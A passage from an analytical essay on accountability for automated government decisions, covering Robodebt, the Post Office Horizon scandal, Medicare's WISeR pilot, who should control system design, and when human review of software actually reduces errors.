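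In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that people can owe an answer even when they did nothing wrong. Suppose a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes, or helps cause, a harm they had a duty to guard against owes such an answer. When a self-driving vehicle crashes, this can include engineers, testers, safety consultants and the user. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias describes.

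Kiener recognises that such abundance is hard to handle in practice. If forty people each owe a household an answer, the household has to write to all forty, and each may be entitled to reply that she did her best. His argument gives the contributors a reason to answer, but it does not create a forum that can make them do so. An institution can do that by naming in advance the person who will answer for the system.

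Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap still had no accepted solution and was widening. He may be right about blame, since ordinary accidents can also be nobody's fault. But even when nobody deserves blame for a harm, someone may still have to explain it.

### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, institutions can wrongly blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for what it did, which protects the technology's reputation.

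Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019) describes how an organisation can make people liable for decisions they have little control over, before anything goes wrong. Border police use software that combines passenger records with other data, such as social media posts, to estimate who might be a smuggler or a terrorist. An officer formally decides whether to search a passenger, but Wagner argues that in practice she follows the software's suggestions, partly because the police use each search to test whether its predictions are right. A European border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller. If the search turns out to be unjustified, the officer is personally liable and the software's developers are not.

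Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for an arrangement in which a person approves decisions that a machine has in effect already made. He lists seven signs of it: the person has little time, few qualifications, heavy liability, poor support, incomplete information or no real power to disagree, or has to adapt to a system that should adapt to her. Some protections in European data protection law cover only fully automated decisions, so an organisation that adds a person to approve them may avoid those protections and gain someone to blame.

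Wagner's evidence about border police comes partly from conversations with people who know the work, and he does not report how often officers ignore the software, so his case is plausible but not measured. His evidence on drivers of partly self-driving cars is firmer. He cites experiments in which drivers took about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is far too long in an emergency.

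His remedy of matching liability to control is sensible. He cites European aviation rules that protect front-line staff from punishment for mistakes in keeping with their training, but not for gross negligence. His suggestion that technical systems share responsibility for decisions is harder to accept, because a program has no job, money or reputation to lose, and blaming it would make the computer a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum described. The organisation that gave the officer 12 seconds should bear her surplus liability.

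### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a coded rule, so by Matthias's account it left no responsibility gap. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry the government set up in 2022, traced the scheme to a proposal by the Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments. The minister for social services put the proposal forward as a budget measure in 2015. The measure was meant to recover overpayments going back to 2010 and relied heavily on income averaging.

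Australian benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided each total evenly across the fortnights. In a simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first half of the year without claiming the benefit. She then loses her job, claims it and truthfully reports no earnings.

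| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit correctly paid | none claimed | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $50 |
| False overpayment | none | $450 |

Averaging turns her annual earnings of $26,000 into $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no work. The scheme calculates that she should have received $50 a fortnight instead of $500, which over 13 fortnights creates a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have changed. The researcher who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission pointed out in The Conversation that it also works badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year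 do not coincide.

People who received a notice could correct the figures, but they might need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. The department no longer had to prove that someone owed money before demanding it. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

Officials had good reason to know that this was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. An early briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed. The commission concluded that he had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed. The commission also rejected as untrue his evidence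 that he had been told averaging was established practice, the Goulburn Post reported. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the findings against him.

Several forums could have stopped the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging when welfare recipients appealed, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Those rulings bound the department only in the individual cases. An appeal by the department would have brought the question before a more senior forum and into public view, but it did not appeal. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, and it criticised the office as well. In 2018 outside lawyers wrote a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department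 never asked them to finish it. Meanwhile, ministers gave the public an incorrect account. The commission found that one of them, Stuart Robert, had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right.

Several bodies could act as forums in Bovens's sense. The tribunal could judge, but its decisions had consequences only for the case in front of it. The Ombudsman could ask questions but did not get honest answers. The Federal Court had both the facts and the power to impose consequences, and the scheme collapsed when a case reached it in 2019. According to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, the government then settled a class action and cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging, and Morrison apologised in June 2020. The New Daily put the settlement at $1.2 billion. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

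Consequences for individuals have come more slowly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on Morrison and five senior officials in March 2026, nearly three years after the Royal Commission finished, and decided against public hearings. It had to determine whether their conduct was corrupt. A forum of the kind Bovens describes would ask a broader question, because an official can be innocent of corruption and still have a great deal to justify.

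Automation increased the scale of Robodebt. A clerk averaging incomes by hand could have produced the same false debts, but the number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year, when staff investigated each discrepancy, to as many as 20,000 a week. Software that applied a lawful rule would not have created these debts. People chose the unlawful rule, removed the staff who might have asked an employer for records, and continued after the warnings.

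### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain's Post Office scandal, the software was faulty. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office required its branches to use Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall between their cash and the amount Horizon showed. Some of these shortfalls were not real. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000. The screen did not respond, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made her branch appear £24,000 short.

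The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it used Horizon's figures to convict hundreds of subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. A change in the law had made this easier. Under an Act of 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, considered this burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

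In principle, the defendant only had to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution would then have to prove the computer was reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing that evidence. To get them, a subpostmaster had to explain what she was looking for, which she could hardly do without having seen them. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for such records before her trial in 2010. Around that time, staff of both companies discussed a fault that gave some branches wrong balances, and noted that it might affect court cases. Nobody told her lawyers, and she went to prison while pregnant.

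The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake. If 10,000 branches have 20 thefts and 20 false shortfalls a year, the software is correct for 99.8% of them. But prosecutors look only at the 40 branches with a shortfall, and in half of those nobody stole anything. A court needs to know how often a reported shortfall is real, and a general assurance that the system works does not provide that figure.

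In 2019 the High Court found that the Post Office's Horizon accounting system had faults that could cause false shortfalls, and that its early version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose Horizon's problems, and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, but did not change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

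A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It dealt mainly with compensation and the effects on victims, and said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams found that some Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. He left most questions of individual blame to a later volume. When the first volume appeared, police had charged nobody at the Post Office or Fujitsu. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice had begun consulting on the presumption. One difficulty is deciding how widely a reform should apply, because a rule requiring proof for every text message and breathalyser reading would bring back the burden that led to the repeal.

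Software faults contributed more to the harm here than in Robodebt, since many of the shortfalls would not have appeared without them. But a false balance leads to a conviction only if people refuse to investigate it, withhold what they know and persuade a court to trust the figure. The subpostmasters were in Elish's crumple zone, because they were liable for the output of a system they could neither inspect nor repair, and their convictions protected its reputation. Horizon also casts doubt on Matthias's confidence that someone can always find the errors in a conventional program. Fujitsu's engineers often could, but the subpostmasters, who needed to find them, had only a screen and a helpline.

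### Fixed rules and complete records

Automation can also make an institution easier to hold to account. The Brookings Institution article points out that it may be impossible to find out what a loan officer was thinking when she refused an applicant, whereas a computer can record the facts it received, the rule it applied and the result. If the city keeps these records along with each version of its program, the councillors can find out exactly why a particular household was refused in January. They can also find out how many other households the same line of code affected, which even an honest official could not tell them about her own judgment.

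A fixed rule also makes a ruling on one case relevant to the others decided by the same rule. When the tribunal in Australia held that averaging could not establish a debt, its reasoning applied to every debt calculated that way. Because the debts shared a rule, the government could cancel them together in 2020. It could have done so years earlier, but nothing obliged the department to apply a ruling against it in one case to the others.

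Records help only if a forum can obtain and trust them. Fujitsu kept detailed logs of branch transactions, but the Post Office often prosecuted without asking for them. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. A subpostmaster with a paper ledger would at least have had her own copy of the evidence. The city could give each household the equivalent by printing on every refusal the income figure it used, the period it covered and the rule it applied. Whenever the benefits office loses an appeal over a rule, the city could also require it to find every other household refused under that rule and report the number to the council.

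## Who should control the design

A refusal letter can state which rule the city applied, but the household may also want to know who chose that rule. Councillors set the heating allowance's income limit of £1,500, but a supplier's programmer may have decided what "a month" means. If the city uses a language model to assess the hardship claims, the company that trained the model has also influenced the result.

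### From the official to the designer

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how two kinds of Dutch decision moved from paper files to software. Officials in the student grants office once judged applicants individually. They gave women less money on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education. At first, computers only stored records and printed letters. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and after that a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

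Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. Then cameras and a central computer took over most cases. The fine depended only on the driver's speed, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who designed the systems. Designers had to define vague terms and decide which databases to connect, so they made policy, as Colorado's programmers did. The designers of the student grant system, for example, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. Politicians approved the new laws and the computer budgets but never openly debated whether they wanted this transfer of power.

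In their follow-up paper, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The software had grown over so many years that even IT experts could not isolate its decision rules. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building thought up new applications and proposed them to managers. The developers had no formal authority, but they steered much of the work.

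The theory applies to offices that make large numbers of routine decisions, and even there some discretion remains. Zouridis and colleagues cite research in which front-line staff kept some freedom of interpretation, partly through how they entered the facts. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve what developers propose. How much control this gives them depends on whether they understand the proposal.

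### Legislatures

An elected legislature has the best claim to make choices that amount to law. Bovens and Zouridis suggest giving legislators a review of the policy choices that each new scheme's software will require. Agencies would then report every year on their systems, which the national audit office or a specialist body could inspect. If the heating allowance had been reviewed this way, councillors would have learned that "a month" had three possible meanings in time to choose one.

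Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, points out that a learning algorithm needs a goal stated in precise mathematical terms, and expects this to increase demand for clearer statutes. But if the legislature doesn't set the goal, someone else can. The developers chose the target for the American healthcare algorithm that ranked patients by predicted costs.

Legislators also have little time and even less technical knowledge. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry into failed government IT projects found that politicians were more enthusiastic than realistic about technology. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a statute cannot specify effective safeguards in advance, because a system's effects depend heavily on how the agency organises its work. A council can reasonably decide the allowance's purpose, the income limit and what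 counts as income, but it cannot supervise every change to the software.

### Agency leadership

Managers can supervise those changes, and Haim thinks they often adopt algorithms to supervise their own staff. In an unemployment office, many officials decide similar claims, and they make mistakes and disagree with one another. Software that recommends a decision in each case leads them to apply the same policy more often, and it can flag decisions that look unusual. Haim argues that new laws and lawsuits have done little to make such offices more accurate or consistent, while internal quality programmes have sometimes done better. He therefore wants agencies to write internal rules for testing and revising their algorithms and for how staff should use the results.

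This would let the head of the benefits office correct or introduce a bad definition within days. As with Colorado's coded rules, American law may require public comment if the software binds the staff, and Haim says it is unclear when an algorithm does so. An agency that calls its software non-binding guidance can still change it quickly and may never have to publish the change. With Robodebt, senior officials needed controlling, and stronger internal management would have given them more power.

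Leaders may also lose control of decisions while keeping the formal authority to approve them. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares AI systems that select documents and draft decisions to the intermediaries of imperial China. Under the Tang dynasty, palace officials who began as messengers gained power by deciding which reports reached the emperor first. A manager who receives a polished draft is in a position similar to the emperor's if checking the underlying records takes far longer than approving the draft.

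Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. This gives little support to the theory that such governments absorb failures before anyone outside notices, because it is equally consistent with their having fewer failures.

### Courts and the thermometer

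An inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature has to show a court that her thermometer is accurate, but she doesn't have to explain how it works. Coglianese argues that American courts can treat machine learning the same way. The agency would describe the algorithm's goal and the type of data it uses, and show that the algorithm meets that goal at least as well as the existing process. Administrative law has never required exhaustive reasons, and courts already defer to agencies on technical questions. Coglianese also expects well-designed software to follow a statute more faithfully than thousands of officials with interests of their own. He worries most that people will lose the chance to explain their situation to someone who listens.

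Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that automation can undermine the reason for having agencies. Congress gives agencies power because they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed. The algorithm recorded no foot problems for an amputee. Severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or help to use the toilet. In federal court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect the errors residents had found. An agency in that position has little basis for asking a court to defer to its expertise.

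The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Coglianese defends agencies that consider their design choices carefully and test the results, and Arkansas did neither well enough. Calo and Citron would allow automation but want agencies to choose technology that strengthens their expertise. All three would therefore accept an agency that employs people who can test its software and reject it. The two sides differ mainly over how likely agencies are to do this, and the Arkansas case alone is not enough evidence to decide that.

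Coglianese's comparison with a thermometer is weaker than his general argument. Food has a temperature whatever the inspector thinks, and a second thermometer can check the first. One of his examples can also be checked. The US veterans' health service uses an algorithm to predict suicide risk, and later events can show how accurate its predictions were. But no instrument can measure how many hours of care a disabled person ought to receive. Comparing an algorithm with the nurses it replaced shows only how closely it matches their judgment, and an agency may be automating because it wants to spend less than the nurses recommended.

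Courts can compel officials to answer questions under oath, which is how the facts in Arkansas came out. They can also order a state to stop using a system, as the federal court did there. But courts act only after someone sues, and they usually decide only the case in front of them. When Calo and Citron wrote, New York was still using the algorithm that the court had barred in Arkansas.

### Front-line professionals

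People who handle cases know which questions on a form make no sense and which circumstances the designers forgot. A nurse who had visited the amputee, for example, would have noticed the missing foot. But people who handle cases may not realise how useful this knowledge is. In the Dutch doctoral thesis *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, Nouws (2026) argues that public servants underestimate their influence on algorithmic systems when they do not think of themselves as designers.

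The objection to giving front-line professionals final control over the design is that many rules exist to restrain them. The officials who cut women's grants because of sewing, for example, were front-line professionals. Their best role before the software goes into use is to supply difficult cases. A benefits clerk could have asked at the first meeting what to do about weekly wages. Once the software is in use, they should report failures to a named manager who has to reply.

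### What an agency gives up when it buys software

Suppliers have engineers whom a small city could not afford to hire, and they can spread the cost of a good system over many customers. This could help bring about the local control Tom Forth hopes for, but a city gains much less if it buys a finished system that it cannot inspect or change.

The purchase contract can settle questions that look like policy. Suppose the city's supplier coded "a month" as four weeks. The council can vote to change this, but the contract determines whether the supplier must make the change, how soon, and who pays for it. If the contract treats the code as a trade secret, the council may not even learn that the definition exists. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, describes a father in Texas who applied for food stamps and Medicaid while living in a car with his young daughter. They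 qualified, but the state's eligibility system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, refused them, and he could not reach anyone who could explain why. According to the article, legal aid lawyers later found that the system had wrongly refused thousands of people.

The public may also not know who supplies the supplier. Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program* reports that Zyter, a company reviewing treatment requests for the US government, uses software from the data company Palantir. This became public only after a campaign group obtained Zyter's application to join the programme.

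### WISeR and payment for denials

That programme shows how payment terms can affect decisions. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, had rarely required patients to get approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in six states. Six technology companies use AI to help review 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain. CMS (2025) announced that doctors in the trial could either ask for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment.

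CMS had good reason to look at these services. Medicare ordinarily pays doctors for each treatment, so they earn more by treating more. Spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

WISeR gives the reviewing companies the opposite incentive. When a company denies a claim before payment, CMS calculates the company's payment from the amount Medicare would have paid, applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from a newsletter that opposes WISeR, puts the companies' share at up to 25% of the savings. It also reports that CMS's actuary warned that they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

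Suppose a company reviews 100 claims worth $1,000 each and keeps 20% of what Medicare saves.

| | Denies 20 claims | Denies 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Spending averted | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Fee before the quality adjustment | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Fee if poor quality costs the second company 10% | $4,000 | $7,200 |

A 10% quality adjustment only slightly reduces the reward for doubling the number of denials. The adjustment would have to halve the fee to remove the reward entirely.

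Under the terms described in National Law Review, a company also gets no payment for refusing advance approval if the doctor applies again and succeeds within 120 days. This limit protects patients whose doctors persist, but the company still profits when a doctor gives up. CMS can also rewrite the terms without a vote. The version history in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) shows that CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, a few weeks before the trial began, by amending the companies' agreements.

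The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS to obtain records of the programme. The records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. If doctors were overusing these services, some of those refusals were right. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a study in the medical journal JAMA that found use of the services had fallen by about 20% compared with other states. The researchers could not tell how much of the lost treatment was wasteful, but at least some patients needed it. A veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain was refused an injection, which was then approved four weeks later.

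CMS has some control over the companies. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS made Virtix submit a plan to correct its failure to decide requests within 72 hours. Lateness is easy to measure, but finding wrongful refusals requires an independent review of the medical records. CMS also maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay (Crowell & Moring, *WISeR Under Scrutiny*), but this does not change what the company earns from the decision.

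Doctors have less control. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, one Seattle doctor complained to the reporter Fu that she did not want an AI program deciding whether a patient crying in front of her deserved treatment. CMS planned to exempt doctors from review, starting in July 2026 in Washington state, if they had made at least ten requests and had a 90% approval rate. In Texas, only 62% of requests were approved at first, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). If each of a doctor's ten requests had a 62% chance of approval, she would have about a 6% chance of reaching the threshold. Her approval rate also depends on the company's own decisions, so a company that profits from refusals influences which doctors are exempt from its review.

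Congress became involved late. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that WISeR was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before launching it. A House committee then voted to block the programme's funding for the next year. By the end of June, neither step had stopped the programme, and no court had suspended it. CMS has also declined to publish the companies' contracts, despite requests from members of Congress.

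Governments can create similar incentives for one another. Marketplace reports that American states face federal penalties if they make too many errors in food stamp payments, and that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications for mistakes. Such a tool can save a state money by catching a household that would have received too much. If the penalty doesn't count wrongful refusals, the state loses nothing when the tool causes one. A better contract would require the supplier to report both kinds of error, and would pay it as much for finding an underpayment as for an overpayment.

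### The people affected

People who apply for benefits suffer when a system is badly designed, and they know things about their circumstances that no database records. Bovens and Zouridis propose panels of users to review a system, along with hardship clauses and online access to the forms and decision trees the agency uses. Anyone could then check a decision or challenge the designers' interpretation in court.

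Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications to investigate for fraud or error. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes how the city consulted its Participation Council, whose members include welfare recipients and their advocates, about the model. The council opposed it, but the city still tested it on real applications. Developers had already corrected a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but in the trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers. The city abandoned it in 2023.

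The advisory council could not veto the project, which continued despite its objections until the city stopped it after the trial. Even so, Amsterdam consulted the people affected and measured the results before using the model widely. Consultation also lets people question whether the city should score applicants for suspicion at all, which a test for bias cannot settle. The usual objection is that a few volunteers cannot speak for every applicant. A city council could partly meet this objection by giving the panel a limited power, such as the right to force a public vote before a system goes into use.

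### Who is entitled to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that people should ask who is entitled to decide before they ask whether the decisions are fair. They criticise Calo and Citron, among others, for confusing legitimacy with qualities such as expertise. For example, a supplier may know more about predicting hardship than anyone on the council but still have no right to decide who gets help.

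Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with power that automation creates or moves. An employer with the lawful power to hire does not necessarily need new permission to use software. But a public agency that automates often brings in outside specialists, who then make policy without the authority that voters gave the agency. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. By supplying it, the company Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

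Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to justify such power. Consent usually fails, because people cannot understand an opaque system and often cannot refuse it. A household that needs the heating allowance, for example, has nowhere else to apply. Public reason, the theory that power must rest on reasons all citizens can accept, leaves many questions about these systems unanswered. They are cautiously optimistic about the third, democratic authorisation, but do not think public acceptance is enough, because people stop questioning systems they use every day.

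Their account could demand too much if every adjustment to the software counted as a new use of power, because a council cannot vote on each one. It can vote on the choices that change who qualifies, and testers can find many of these by running past applications through different versions of the program. A programmer who codes the £1,500 limit exactly as the council wrote it gains no power over households. If she decides that a month means four weeks, she gains power over them until the council adopts or replaces her definition.

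### Limits set by a model's developer

A city that uses a general-purpose language model also inherits decisions made by the company that built it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In October 2026 the company announced a revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

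In the benefits office, the developer would be the city or its supplier, and the user would be a caseworker or an applicant. The council could define "undue hardship" for the model, but it could not change the highest level of instructions. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these come only from the Model Spec. Those limits may seldom affect a heating allowance. Under the Spec, models should also generally work out what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally, which could matter more often. That approach suits the hardship clause, but for the income limit, the city would need to say plainly that it wants the rule applied as written, or leave that calculation to ordinary code.

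The company can also change the arrangement. The October revision moved a principle about controlling and reporting side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. Suppose caseworkers let the model update household records, and the city had relied on that principle to stop the model from altering records it didn't need to change. The city would now have to write its own instruction and prevent caseworkers from removing it.

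A published specification is more than many suppliers offer, and a company's limits can stop an agency from misusing a model. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, its current models do not yet fully follow the specification, so the city has to test the model itself. Its contract could require notice before the model changes and enough time to rerun a set of past hardship claims on the new version. Or the city could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Nobody could then change the model without the city's knowledge, though the developer's choices would still affect how it behaves.

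## Human review and the power to override

Testing software before use will not remove every error, so a city may also ask an official to check the software's decisions. Human review means a person examines a machine's output before or after it takes effect. An override happens when the reviewer replaces that output with a different decision.

The benefits office could arrange review in three ways. With prior approval, no letter goes out until an official has confirmed the software's recommendation. With monitoring, letters go out automatically while an official watches for exceptions, such as a sudden rise in refusals. With review on appeal, an official looks at a case only after a household complains. Prior approval takes the most staff time. Appeals usually take the least, and they let households explain what went wrong, which gives the official information the software never had. But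 appeals help only people who complain, and hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment.

### What the reviewer is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers often put a person into an automated decision without saying what that person should do. The paper lists nine possible roles.

| Role | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
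| Corrective | Fixing a wrong income figure, allowing for a dialysis machine, or noticing a bias against one group |
| Resilience | Taking over when the software breaks down |
| Justificatory | Giving a household reasons that it can accept or dispute |
| Dignitary | Making sure that a person has considered the household's case |
| Accountability | Answering for the decision |
| Stand-in | Showing that the city has done something about the risks of automation |
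| Friction | Slowing the process down |
| Warm body | Keeping a job |
| Interface | Helping applicants to use the system |

These roles need different powers. An official who helps applicants with the online form does not need the power to override decisions, but one who corrects errors needs time, the case file and the authority to change the result. An official who signs 400 letters a day may be an adequate stand-in but correct almost no errors. One person can also hold roles that conflict. For example, a reviewer who slows decisions down for safety also delays help for a household with no heating.

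Error rates can show only how well a reviewer corrects errors. If a city wants a person to consider each case out of respect for the applicant, evidence that people make more mistakes than software doesn't refute that reason, though it does show that acting on it would mean more mistakes.

Crootof and colleagues also warn against assuming that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The machine changes the person's job. An official who used to weigh hardship claims now has to spot a few bad recommendations among many good ones, and she may be much worse at that.

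### When review reduces errors

A reviewer corrects some mistakes and introduces others. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the wrong decisions are the errors she missed plus the ones she added:

total error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

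This is lower than *e* only if *e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*, which means that she corrects more decisions than she spoils.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions on the heating allowance and gets 5% of them wrong. An official reviews them all. She corrects 40% of the wrong decisions (200 of 500) but wrongly changes 3% of the correct ones (285 of 9,500). The city ends up with 585 wrong decisions, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. It rises even though she leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone, because there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

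The same official would improve a worse machine.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after her review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 3.57% |

Her review corrects as many errors as it introduces when the machine's error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 7%. As software improves, a reviewer must be more reluctant to override it for her review to help.

The city can improve these results with the same official by choosing which cases she reviews. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 120 wrong decisions and reverses 21 correct ones, and the error rate falls to about 4%. The city might also let her overturn refusals but not approvals. Her mistaken overrides would then cost the city some money but would never leave an eligible household without heating.

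The formula counts all errors as equally bad and review as free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, reviewing an item lowers the expected loss only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the probability that the machine is right, *r* the probability that the item is still wrong after review, *c* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the cost of an error. If a wrong decision on the allowance costs £200, a review costs £10 and 2% of reviewed cases stay wrong, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.05, or 93%. An official should see only the cases where the software has less than a 93% chance of being right. If an error cost £2,000, the threshold would be 97.5%. The city therefore needs different thresholds for different decisions, and software whose stated confidence is accurate.

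### The control problem

Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the software is wrong in one case in 1,000 and an official reviews 100 cases a day, she will encounter an error about once every ten working days.

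Researchers call the difficulty people have in catching an automated system's errors the control problem. Reviewers' attention lapses, and they come to trust the system, since someone who has seen a machine succeed 1,000 times reasonably expects it to succeed again. They also lose skill when they no longer make the decisions themselves. Finally, an organisation may have brought in a computer because people could not do the task well enough, so its staff are poorly placed to spot the computer's errors. Experts are as vulnerable as beginners, and training helps little.

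The control problem is worst for machines that are good but imperfect. People stay alert when a system often fails, and their inattention does little harm when it almost never fails, as with a car's automatic gearbox. Much of the evidence comes from aircraft and cars, where a supervisor may have seconds to react. A benefits official has more time, so slow reactions should matter less to her, but I see nothing that similarly protects her from misplaced trust or loss of practice.

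### Experiments with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or face another arrest if released. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people improve on such a score. They recruited 554 people online, gave each one written profiles of 25 real defendants, and asked how likely each defendant was to violate the terms of release. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew which ones had violated the terms. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score about as accurate as the ones courts use.

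People who did not see the score wrongly predicted a violation for 17.7% of the defendants who committed none, compared with 14.8% for people who saw it and 10.1% for the score alone. Seeing the score therefore improved people's predictions, but their adjustments to it left them less accurate than the score alone. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the score outperformed it, and more confident participants tended to be less accurate. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones.

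These participants were members of the public working for a few dollars. Besides race and gender, the profiles they saw contained only the facts that the score already used, so they had almost nothing useful to add. The experiment is good evidence that people are bad at second-guessing a score when they have only the same data. It did not test how well reviewers do when they have information that the software lacks.

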